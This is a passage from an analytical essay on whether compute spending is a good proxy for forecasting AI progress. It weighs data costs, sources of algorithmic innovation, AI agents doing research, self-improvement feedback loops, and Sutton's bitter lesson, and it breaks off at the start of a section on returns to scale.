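Good training problems can cost much more than the compute used to learn from them. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang consider SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries. Its training used $360 of compute and 600 high-quality examples, which they estimate would cost about $60,000 to produce, or 167 times the cost of the compute. For MiniMax's M1 model, they compare $500,000 of compute with 140,000 training examples, which at $100 each would have cost $14 million, or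 28 times the cost of the compute.

The $100 is a guess at the price of having a person label each example. Zhu and Kang point out that their conclusion would hold even if the guess were off by a factor of ten. But a developer that takes its answers from another company's model, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with Claude, pays far less.

For the market as a whole, Zhu and Kang estimate that the main data-labeling companies' 2024 revenue was about 3.1 times the cost of the final training runs for leading models. But final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, so if other developers are similar, the labeling bill would be about a third of spending on R&D compute.

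The growth rates fit the correlation claim less well. Zhu and Kang estimate that spending on labeling grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while the cost of final runs grew 1.3-fold. They caution that much of the growth in labeling came from one company, Mercor, and that they don't expect growth that fast to continue. Even so, a forecaster who had inferred data spending from final runs that year would have missed nearly all of the increase.

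### Borrowing from fields with plenty of data

Barnett's last solution to a data shortage was transfer, in which a developer pre-trains a model on plentiful data and then adapts it to a field where data are scarce. If the two fields are similar, more pre-training can make up for much of the missing data. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 had performed well on a wide range of language tasks with very little task-specific training. He concluded that compute would limit the automation of intellectual work more than data would.

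Kim and colleagues measured something close to this with mathematical text. They continued training a pre-trained model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics, using repetition and averaging, and it outperformed a model given standard training on the full 73 billion tokens. Extra compute thus replaced about 95% of the specialist text, though the developer still needed the other 5%.

Robotics is the usual counterexample. A developer can use compute to simulate a robot for millions of hours, but the simulator never matches real friction, soft objects or worn parts exactly. Many roboticists have argued that this gap is large and hard to close. Barnett accepted that it might be, and noted that researchers had rarely tried to measure it. A robot's owner can check whether it has folded a shirt, but has to wait for the robot to fold it each time.

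### What the data would cost

Developers have paid almost nothing for most of their training text. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) studied 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 and estimated that paying people to write the training text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training run. They use this to argue that developers owe the writers compensation.

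The estimate shows forecasters how much of the real input never appears in any budget. Compute looks like the main cost of progress while the stock of free text lasts. If developers had to pay people to write the next few trillion tokens, a tenfold increase in compute would come with a far larger bill for text. At that price, developers would buy smaller amounts of more valuable data and use compute to get more out of it, rather than pay to rewrite the internet.

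AI developers already buy some data. The news site 404 Media tracked a shipment of rare books to an Amazon AI training facility (reported in Willison 2026). In *A Stargate for Data*, Depue predicts that developers will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030 and will invest as much in data as in compute. If so, compute spending could still indicate total investment, because spending on compute and data would grow together, but developers would be buying the data with money they could have spent on chips.

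### How far "partly" reaches

For general text, the tested methods reduce the amount of data needed by a factor of roughly three to ten. Under the square-root rule, developers need twice as much text each year, so a saving of that size covers between one and a half and three and a half years of growth. If the effects of rephrasing and Kim and colleagues' methods multiplied, the saving would be about 18-fold, or a little over four years. No experiment has shown that they do, and the 5.17-fold figure assumes unlimited compute. A developer that also went from 2,000 tokens per parameter to 20 could gain about three more years, if its customers would pay for a much larger model. Compute could therefore postpone a shortage of text by roughly two to seven years, which is shorter than the period most compute-centric forecasts cover.

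For mathematics, programming and games, the limit is much further away. Once people have written the problems and a program can check the answers, a developer can keep using compute to generate more attempts. People are still needed, but that need grows with the number and variety of problems rather than the number of attempts.

Compute yields little useful data for tasks where only a person or a physical trial can tell whether a model has succeeded. Barnett himself thought hard-to-obtain data on some essential tasks could delay widespread automation, though he doubted the delay would reach 30 years. He also noted that people can do nearly 40% of American jobs entirely from home. That is a generous upper limit on the share of work for which a forecaster could leave data out of the forecast, since there is no quick way to check the results of many of those jobs, such as management or legal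 advice.

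## Whether compute can buy ideas

The causal claim holds that compute can produce better algorithms as well as data. How far it can depends on where better algorithms come from. In his article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett lists three possible sources:

- Insight: someone works out a better method, and developers adopt it quickly.
- Scale: a method works badly on small machines and only becomes useful once hardware has improved enough.
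- Experiment: researchers have many plausible ideas, and finding the few that help takes a lot of compute.

Suppose the supply of AI chips stopped growing, but every researcher kept working. If algorithms improve through insight, progress would continue as before. If they improve through scale, progress would stop once researchers had found the methods that suit existing machines. If they improve through experiment, progress would continue at whatever rate the existing chips allowed, and would probably slow as the remaining ideas got harder to find. So compute can stand in for ideas in a forecast only to the extent that algorithms improve through scale and experiment.

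### Why similar rates of progress prove little

Barnett's argument from similar rates of progress in hardware and algorithms draws on *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013), in which the economist Robin Hanson thought the similarity needed an explanation. A few huge companies make computer hardware, whereas many small groups develop algorithms, mostly by copying each other and working on their own special problems. It would be odd if such different processes just happened to progress at the same rate.

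Hanson considered four explanations. Both technologies are digital, so formal reasoning might speed up both. Both kinds of engineer use software tools, which keep improving. Better algorithms might make better hardware possible. Or there might always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, most of which researchers can't explore until hardware improves. He thought the last explanation best fit what he had heard about how people design algorithms. He later added that people might already know better algorithms that need too much computation to be worth using on small machines. These two versions of his hardware theory correspond to Barnett's experiment and scale explanations.

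The rates he quotes are only loosely similar. Over 15 years, computers became 43 million times faster at a production-planning problem, with processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms 43,000. Over 25 years of solving a common type of linear equations, hardware contributed a factor of 10^4 and software 10^6. Over 30 years of simulating many bodies that attract each other, hardware contributed 10^7 and software 10^10. Counted in orders of magnitude, software improved about one and a half times as fast as hardware in all three cases, which amounts to a thousandfold difference in the last.

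Even if hardware and algorithms improved at identical rates, that would not show that hardware drives algorithms, since the same money may pay for both. The examples may also be unrepresentative. One survey Hanson quotes says it chose its physics simulations after the fact because software had sped them up.

Measured software progress can also depend on hardware. Suppose an old method takes n² steps to solve a problem of size n, and a new one takes n × log₂ n steps. The new method is about 100 times faster at n = 1,000 and about 50,000 times faster at n = 1,000,000. If engineers tackle larger problems as computers improve, the measured gain from software keeps growing for years without any new ideas, because better hardware makes the old idea more valuable.

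Hanson suggested a way to test his theory. Computers had stopped getting much faster at calculations that must run one after another, but were still improving at calculations that can run in parallel. If hardware progress drives algorithmic progress, improvement should slow from then on for sequential algorithms but not for parallel ones. A cause common to all algorithms, such as better programming tools, would not produce this split. Hanson didn't report testing this prediction.

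### What published innovations cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett who wrote for Epoch AI) measured how much compute researchers had used to develop particular ideas. He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those from earlier versions of these models. For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train all the models for the original paper and recorded how much hardware the researchers had used.

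Some important ideas took very little compute. The Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to train on one machine with eight chips. One H100 running at full speed could do that in about 11 hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. Most were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations, so researchers didn't have to train a model to check that the result was as good. Developing them could still take a lot of hardware. To develop ZeRO, a method for spreading the training of a large model across many chips, researchers used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s, but only briefly.

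Among innovations that used substantial compute, FLOP per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The compute a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the compute cost of an innovation roughly doubled annually. This suggests that experiments are becoming more important, or at least that researchers use more compute when they can get it.

The training compute of the largest models grew about 4.6-fold a year. Relative to those models, the compute used in the experiments behind a published innovation shrank by a factor of about 20 every five years. This is evidence against the idea that experiments are useful only near the size of the largest models. The comparison is loose, however, because many of the papers came from groups that never trained one of the largest models.

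Peter Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If he is right, many ideas come from insight or small experiments, and a forecaster can't infer their number from compute.

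His figures understate what researchers used because they leave out unpublished failed experiments and later work to check that an innovation still helps in much larger models. If the true total were ten times the published one, it would match the level his trend reaches two and a half years later. He also had no data on innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret.

However, most of these researchers had little reason to save compute. If compute had been limited, they could have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones earlier. Compute limits may also matter more in the future. If the trends continue, the median innovation that uses substantial compute will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

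### Ideas that pay off at scale

Counting innovations treats them all as equally valuable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure the value of each. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms for pre-training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error.

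Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, they made the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network most researchers used for language before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so some of the gains overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token. That raised the total to about 76 times, which is 290 times too small to explain the earlier estimate.

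Most of that gap closed when they looked at larger amounts of compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, because a Transformer's error falls faster than an LSTM's as compute grows.

Suppose the old network's error, above the minimum possible, falls in proportion to C^(−p) as its training compute C grows, and the new network's error falls in proportion to C^(−q). A new network trained with C FLOP then does as well as an old one trained with g × C FLOP, where:

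**g = constant × C^(q/p − 1)**

If p and q are equal, the new design's advantage is the same factor at every scale, as the forecasting formula assumes. If q is larger than p, the advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year and that the Transformer's advantage grows 63% a year as a result. This implies an exponent of about 0.35, so ten times the compute makes the advantage of the same design about 2.2 times as large.

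They extrapolated these curves to the compute budgets of 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers gave a gain of 352 times. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for balancing text and parameters multiplied that by 3.7, and changes that help equally at every scale multiplied it by another 2.6. Together, these factors explain a gain of about 3,360 times, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the explained gain, and the switch to Transformers alone for 72%.

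These two changes show that the compute used to develop an idea is only loosely related to the idea's value. The Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop. Hoffmann and colleagues used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP on Chinchilla alone, about 15,000 times as much, for a gain about a hundredth the size.

Compute still mattered for the Transformer, since most of its eventual advantage appeared only when developers trained much larger models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones. A researcher with only a few chips would discard such a method. So compute can help researchers recognize a good idea even if coming up with it took almost no resources.

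The findings also affect how forecasters should extrapolate past algorithmic progress. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers of the same size stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% rate will badly overestimate progress if compute stops growing, because growth in compute was causing the increase.

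Cunningham and colleagues accept that past gains have been larger at larger scales, but suggest this may be because developers expected to have large machines and found methods that suit them. With fewer chips, developers would have had more reason to look for methods that work well with little compute, as academic laboratories already do. If this is right, freezing compute would redirect algorithmic progress but might not stop it.

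The LSTM comparison is also a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained models that are very small by current standards, and researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but very little time on LSTMs. With better tuning, an LSTM might fall less far behind. The two scale-dependent changes still explain most of the gain accounted for in the study when the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. But the study didn't test changes to training data, which the researcher Beren Millidge says account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. If he is right, whether compute can buy ideas depends largely on whether it can buy data.

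### Compute against researchers

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated how much research depends on compute and how much on the people doing it. They collected the compute and performance of 151 deep-learning models that researchers published between 2012 and 2021 for two computer-vision tasks. To estimate the skill of each team, they trained a neural network on the publication records of machine-learning researchers. They then studied the production of ideas with a standard formula from growth economics:

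**new ideas per year = B × K^β × L^γ × A^θ**

K is research capital, which in deep learning is mostly compute. L is the number of researchers, adjusted for skill in their data, A is the stock of existing ideas, and B is a constant. The exponents measure how strongly each input affects the production of new ideas. If β is 0.25, for example, doubling compute produces about 19% more ideas, and ten times the compute produces 78% more. If β is still 0.25 and γ is 0.4, a value they use in one illustration, a laboratory that lost half its researchers could make up for the loss with about three times the compute.

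They found that a competitive firm doing deep-learning research would be about five times as capital-intensive as science and engineering research in the United States. Capital equipment makes up about 6% of research spending in those fields at American universities. So compute contributes to progress in vision research, much more than laboratory equipment does in other fields.

Whether compute buys ideas is less clear. A team can get better accuracy by training a larger network with an old method, and in the data this looks like compute producing progress. An earlier study they cite found that compute explained 71% of the variation in performance on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition benchmark, but some of that is the effect of larger networks. The formula also guarantees that enough compute can always make up for missing researchers, although they report similar results with other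 elasticities.

### Compute that does the research

In the research described so far, people had the ideas and used compute to test them. Developers now also use compute to run AI systems that write research code, carry out experiments and sometimes choose which experiment to do next.

Most figures on this question come from the companies that sell the systems. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less to grow that much, so the figure mainly shows how new the practice is.

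Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. It used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose what to work on. OpenAI also reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

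If the figures are even roughly right, compute is turning from an indicator of research labor into a source of it. Until recently, a forecaster who saw a developer buy more chips could infer that it had probably hired more researchers too. A developer that runs agents can get more research labor from the chips without hiring anyone. Headcount might then stop rising with compute, which would normally be evidence against the proxy, even though total research labor was still growing.

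Past ratios of compute to progress could then mislead forecasters in either direction. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year in the period those ratios come from. If a developer's compute grows 3.7-fold a year, a constant share of that compute runs agents, and each agent needs 2.5 times less compute every year, the developer's AI workforce grows about ninefold a year. Progress could then be much faster than the old ratios imply. But chips that run agents can't train models or run experiments at the same time, so if the agents aren't very useful, the developer will make less progress per FLOP than before.

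*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, shows how much depends on the share of research that AI can do at all. In his model, research consists of many tasks that complement each other. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share α. Extra compute produces more AI labor, but only for that share. Even with unlimited compute, research can therefore go no faster than:

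**human researchers alone × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))**

σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61 and a range from 0 to 0.83. The table shows the largest possible speed-up from unlimited compute.

| Share of research tasks that AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 | about 760,000 |

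The first row uses Anthropic's figure, which covers work that Claude leads under human supervision, so the share it can do alone is probably lower. At Anthropic's figure, with Tadepalli's central value, no amount of compute could make research much more than twice as fast. At 90%, adding compute could produce almost any speed-up a developer could afford. A forecaster therefore can't use one fixed exchange rate between compute and research labor, because the rate changes as AI improves.

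### Whether the loop sustains itself

If better AI and faster research reinforce each other strongly enough, they will cause a software-only singularity, and a forecast based on compute will miss the acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers. The first is how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. The second is how much AI ability increases as algorithms improve. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and estimate that a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The third is how much each extra point increases research effort. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so this increase must be at least 15%.

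They estimate that each point has recently raised productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

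Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest improvements probably added more than the early ones. The threshold may have risen too. If OpenAI's use of agents has made research effort grow much faster than threefold a year without a matching speedup in algorithmic progress, the first number is now below 1 and each point must add more than 15%.

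Tadepalli gets a closer result by separating efficiency, how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute, from capability, the share of tasks it can do. He finds that both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks people still have to do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

For efficiency, he compares the fall in the compute needed for a fixed task, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these rates is 1.07, just above the required value of 1. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. This gives a ratio of 3.45, so efficiency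 is the more likely obstacle.

When Tadepalli varied the inputs within plausible ranges, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, though he stresses that this isn't the probability that the loop will sustain itself. The result also depends on what counts as research input. Tadepalli counts only staff. Ho and Whitfill's figures, which also include compute, imply that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, which would lower the efficiency ratio to 0.79 and cause the loop to fade. His model also leaves out the compute that agents need for training and experiments, so its agents never wait for chips to test an idea.

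A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe suggests that agents may run out of ideas quickly. METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people also compete to train quickly. Human contributors' time cost about $2,500 for every 1% of speed-up. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of compute. The agents' results come from a single run and may not be typical. Still, people kept finding improvements with further spending when agents did not, so the cost of an agent's early ideas may be a poor guide to the cost of later ones.

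Agents may also be good at improving only some parts of AI development. If two processes each take half of the compute needed to train a model, and agents make one of them 100 times more efficient, the whole becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other process still takes as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to do best where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and worse where results are hard to check, such as designing new kinds of network. If so, progress might speed up for a while and then slow down.

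### Proposals and sequence

Compute can test an idea only after someone or something has proposed it. A developer with plenty of chips can try thousands of variations on a network, but the search won't find the Transformer if none of them resembles it. More chips help most when researchers already have more good proposals than they can test, as Hanson assumed.

AI systems might supply the proposals too. Anthropic compared decisions by its Mythos Preview model with those of human researchers in April 2026 and reported that the model's were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models it released in 2025. But choosing well between options is easier than thinking of one nobody had considered. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly relative to human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both the judgment and the execution of AI researchers.

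More copies of a mediocre researcher may not help much either. Tadepalli objects to standard growth models because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Researchers working in parallel also duplicate each other's work. If progress grows with the square root of research effort, ten times as many agents produce only about 3.2 times as much progress.

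Some experiments also depend on the results of others. Suppose a team must make three design choices with ten options each, and the best option at each step depends on the choices before it. If it makes the choices one after another, it needs 30 experiments in three rounds. To finish in a single round, it must test all 1,000 combinations, which takes 33 times as much compute. With a fourth choice, testing every combination takes 250 times as much compute as making the choices in sequence. If each round takes a month, the extra chips save two months with three choices and three months with four.

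## What the bitter lesson adds

Defenders of compute as a proxy often add an argument from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems, and that simpler methods using more compute have then outperformed them. Matthew Barnett cites the essay in his article for Epoch AI as evidence that impressive results came only after compute had become cheap enough for simple, "blind" techniques to work.

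### The argument

Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In chess, most programmers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through huge numbers of positions. In Go, programmers used human knowledge to avoid search, but about 20 years after Kasparov's defeat, programs that combined search with self-play did far better. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition in which some teams relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to teams using statistical methods that needed much more computation. In computer vision, researchers once designed detectors for edges and simple shapes by hand, but neural networks that learn what to look for now perform much better.

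Sutton's explanation for the pattern amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The cost of compute falls exponentially, so researchers have massively more of it within slightly longer than a typical research project lasts.
2. Most researchers nonetheless work as if their compute were fixed. In that case, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system.
3. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, partly because the added complexity makes it harder to use more compute.
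4. Search (trying many possible solutions) and learning (adjusting a system from examples or experience) go on improving as compute grows.

Conclusion: in the long run, search and learning beat methods that rely on built-in knowledge, and by a large margin.

Sutton hedged the last premise, writing that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily". He thought that relying on human knowledge and relying on compute need not conflict, but that they tend to in practice, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other and researchers become attached to their approach.

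### From the long run to a date

Sutton's conclusion ranks two kinds of method, but he gives no rate of progress, compute requirement or date. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as an interested non-expert outsider, asks whether "ultimately" means in five, 20 or 100 years.

How long a general method takes to catch up with a system that has built-in knowledge depends on numbers that the argument leaves out. If the system has stopped improving and the general method needs 100 times today's compute to match it, the general method catches up when compute has grown 100-fold. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, Sutton used a doubling of compute every 18 months as the standard rate. But in *A Better Lesson*, his reply a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks noted that some computer architects saw the doubling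 time for a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty.

| Growth of compute | Years to grow 100-fold | Years to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 20 years (a single chip, on the pessimistic reports) | 133 | 266 |
| 35% a year (Sevilla's figure for better hardware) | 15 | 31 |
| Doubles every 18 months | 10 | 20 |
| 4.6-fold a year (the largest training runs) | 3 | 6 |

Sutton's explanation rests on falling costs, but the last row also reflects rising spending. Nielsen guessed that compute per dollar might still improve a million-fold or more over the next few decades, and that organizations would become willing to pay many millions of dollars to train a network. At 35% a year, a million-fold improvement takes 46 years. Growth in spending has to slow long before that, and the wait for the general method would then lengthen toward those in the slower rows of the table.

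Even knowing how fast compute would grow, someone who had drawn the lesson from Deep Blue's victory in 1997 could have predicted only that search and learning would eventually win at Go too, not that it would take another 20 years. At Sutton's standard rate, compute grows about 10,000-fold in that time.

The bitter lesson also gives no way to tell which method will keep scaling. In speech recognition, the winning statistical systems used hidden Markov models, but deep learning later overtook them. A forecaster who had extrapolated the performance of hidden Markov models would have correctly favored statistical methods but mispredicted how performance would improve.

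### How Sutton chose the cases

Sutton picked four fields in which search or learning had already won and left out the fields where they had lost. Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and that human understanding has brought far more progress in factoring large whole numbers than faster chips have. He thinks that dismissing these as non-AI problems comes close to defining AI as whatever is difficult to do with traditional programming, and under that definition the lesson could hardly be wrong.

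His examples only slightly weaken a forecast of AI, because a model that can write software doesn't need to replace the calculator. A stronger objection comes from scientific problems on which machine learning does well partly because people built knowledge into the models. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialized models, reports that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared neural networks that calculate the forces between atoms. Some had a symmetry of physics built in, so that if a molecule turns, the predicted forces turn with it. Those networks kept their advantage as scale grew, at least over the range tested, so a general method would not catch up with more compute alone.

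Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher whom Nielsen quotes, suggests that the lesson applies mainly where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Physicists can write down a symmetry exactly, but nobody can do the same for what a cat looks like. This would explain both Sutton's cases and the exceptions. It would also make the lesson more useful to forecasters, since most office work relies on knowledge that is hard to express mathematically.

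*The Next Decade in AI* (2020) raises a different problem with the selection, which is that games, object classification and speech recognition are closed-ended, while common sense is open-ended. Language models have since weakened this objection by handling open-ended requests, and Sutton has said that their success with language surprised him. But he doubts that they are a clean example of his lesson, so the best new evidence for it comes from a case he disputes.

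*Epistemic Compression* (2026) points to another limit, arguing that the lesson assumes unlimited data from a world that doesn't change. Where data are scarce and conditions shift, as in medicine, extra computation may only fit a model more closely to noise. The paper's example is a doctor who refuses to use a patient's time of admission as a predictor, because she has causal knowledge that more data would not supply.

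### Where the human work went

Brooks accepted that Sutton had many good examples, but thought he had underestimated the human effort behind them. Image recognition, then one of deep learning's most celebrated successes, relied on convolution, in which a network applies the same small detector across the whole picture. People built that in because an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks argued that making a network learn this from scratch would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

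Brooks also gave an example where people had built in too little knowledge. A network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. A person would not, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but the network had not learned to recognize a color under changing light. Engineers could fix this with many more labeled pictures, but he considers that "just as much building knowledge in" as programming the rule directly, since people have to collect and label the pictures.

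The winners in Sutton's other cases also contained human work. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge. Nielsen describes one, about rooks behind certain pawns, that was critical in the second game against Kasparov. He guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have trounced a self-taught program in 1997. DeepMind later removed the expert features, and its program AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules alone. But AlphaZero kept convolution and a method for searching through possible moves. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) counts both as built-in knowledge and argues that the program would probably have done worse without them, though it concedes that nobody had systematically tested which kinds of built-in knowledge help.

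Sutton can accept most of this. He wrote in the essay that modern vision networks use convolution, and he told Sequoia Capital that "you need fancy algorithms", provided they scale with compute. He objected to building in knowledge about the content of a field, such as how good chess players think, not to human invention in general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a compatible distinction: developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system still benefits from concentrating on proteins.

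This defense of the lesson makes it less useful as a defense of compute-centric forecasts. Critics of these forecasts say that progress also needs new ideas, and the Transformer, convolution and self-play were all new ideas. Because they were ideas that scale, a forecaster can infer which kind of idea is likely to last, but not how many researchers it takes to find one. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces the slogan "Scale Is All You Need" to Sutton's essay and argues that scale is necessary but not sufficient.

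Data also contributed. Sutton attributes the success of deep learning in speech recognition partly to "huge training sets", which came from recordings of people. Deep Blue needed no such data, and Go programs could generate theirs through self-play. So only chess and Go come close to showing what compute can do by itself, while in speech and vision compute and data grew together. *Understanding the World Through Action* (2021) restates the lesson to include large amounts of both, and adds the corollary that whatever limits the size of models or datasets will eventually become the bottleneck.

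Brooks concluded that researchers should compare the total cost of each approach, including human ingenuity, which he thought every success so far had needed in large amounts. Compute is supposed to stand in for that total. If people's work has moved from writing rules to designing networks and preparing data, compute can still be a good proxy as long as this work grows with it, but Sutton's history doesn't show whether it does.

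### Whether language models follow the lesson

Many people have used the essay to justify building ever larger language models, which can use enormous amounts of compute. Sutton is less sure that it justifies them. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models scale with compute "up to the limits of the Internet", but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. By 2026 he was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they scaled enormously while there was text to absorb but, in his view, will be held back once it runs out.

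He doesn't think developers can escape this by generating data. He called synthetic data "a big mistake", because any program people write to produce it describes a much smaller world than the real one. Khurram Javed, with whom he founded the company Oak Lab in 2026, gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. An expert would have to work out what training data the drone needed before anyone could generate it. Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that newer self-driving car companies train largely in simulation. Javed answered that engineers have to build the simulation and keep correcting it when it fails to match real driving.

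Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that a limited resource can still take developers a long way. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which won't last but which civilization needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. AlphaGo, which started from human games, was superhuman before AlphaZero surpassed it without them. Developers have trained language models by trial and error to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he thinks they couldn't have done without first training the models on human text.

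Sutton anticipated this in the interview. He said that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added scalable methods later, but that in practice this had always turned out badly because they got locked into the first approach. He acknowledged that this explanation was speculation. The AlphaGo example suggests that Sutton may be right about which method is best in the end, and Patel about which reaches a given ability first. A forecaster predicting when AI will first reach some ability should care more about the second question.

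According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), the AI researcher granted that the field has no single clean algorithm that developers could unleash on the world. But he doubted that AlphaZero shows one is possible, since Go is a closed game with fixed rules.

Patel conceded that language models need vast numbers of examples, depend on human data that will run out, and learn nothing while customers use them, which is when they consume most of their compute. If models could learn during use, the compute that serves customers would also improve them, and forecasts based on training compute would leave out a large part of what drives progress.

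### Software that follows hardware, after a delay

Self-play illustrates what the lesson does support. Long before AlphaGo, Gerry Tesauro used reinforcement learning to build TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that could beat the best human players. Sutton described AlphaGo to Patel as in some sense "merely a scaling up of that process", with an innovation in how it searched. The central idea already existed, and people put it to use once they had the hardware. Competition makes this likely to happen again, because anyone who finds a method that can use the new compute will beat those who don't.

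The bitter lesson is a reason to expect researchers to find and adopt methods suited to growing compute. A forecaster can treat each algorithm's limited range as a temporary obstacle only if they do. The lesson also supports the causal claim that software follows hardware. By Sutton's account, if compute were frozen, researchers would return to building in human knowledge, and progress would continue for a while and then level off.

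The lesson gives much less support to any particular forecast, because it doesn't limit how long the method can lag behind the hardware. Sutton's own estimates of when human-level AI will arrive depend on breakthroughs rather than FLOP. In a 2025 interview, IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he put the chance at 25% within five years and 50% within 15, and said that more compute was useful but not the core of intelligence. In July 2026 he told an audience in Shanghai that he could not yet build the design he proposes, and that human-level AI might take five, ten or 20 years, as 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*.

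If a method arrives five years after the hardware it needs, the delay matters more to a forecast than most errors in its compute figures. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, those five years push back the date as much as underestimating the required compute by a factor of 100,000.

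## Whether returns to scale are steady

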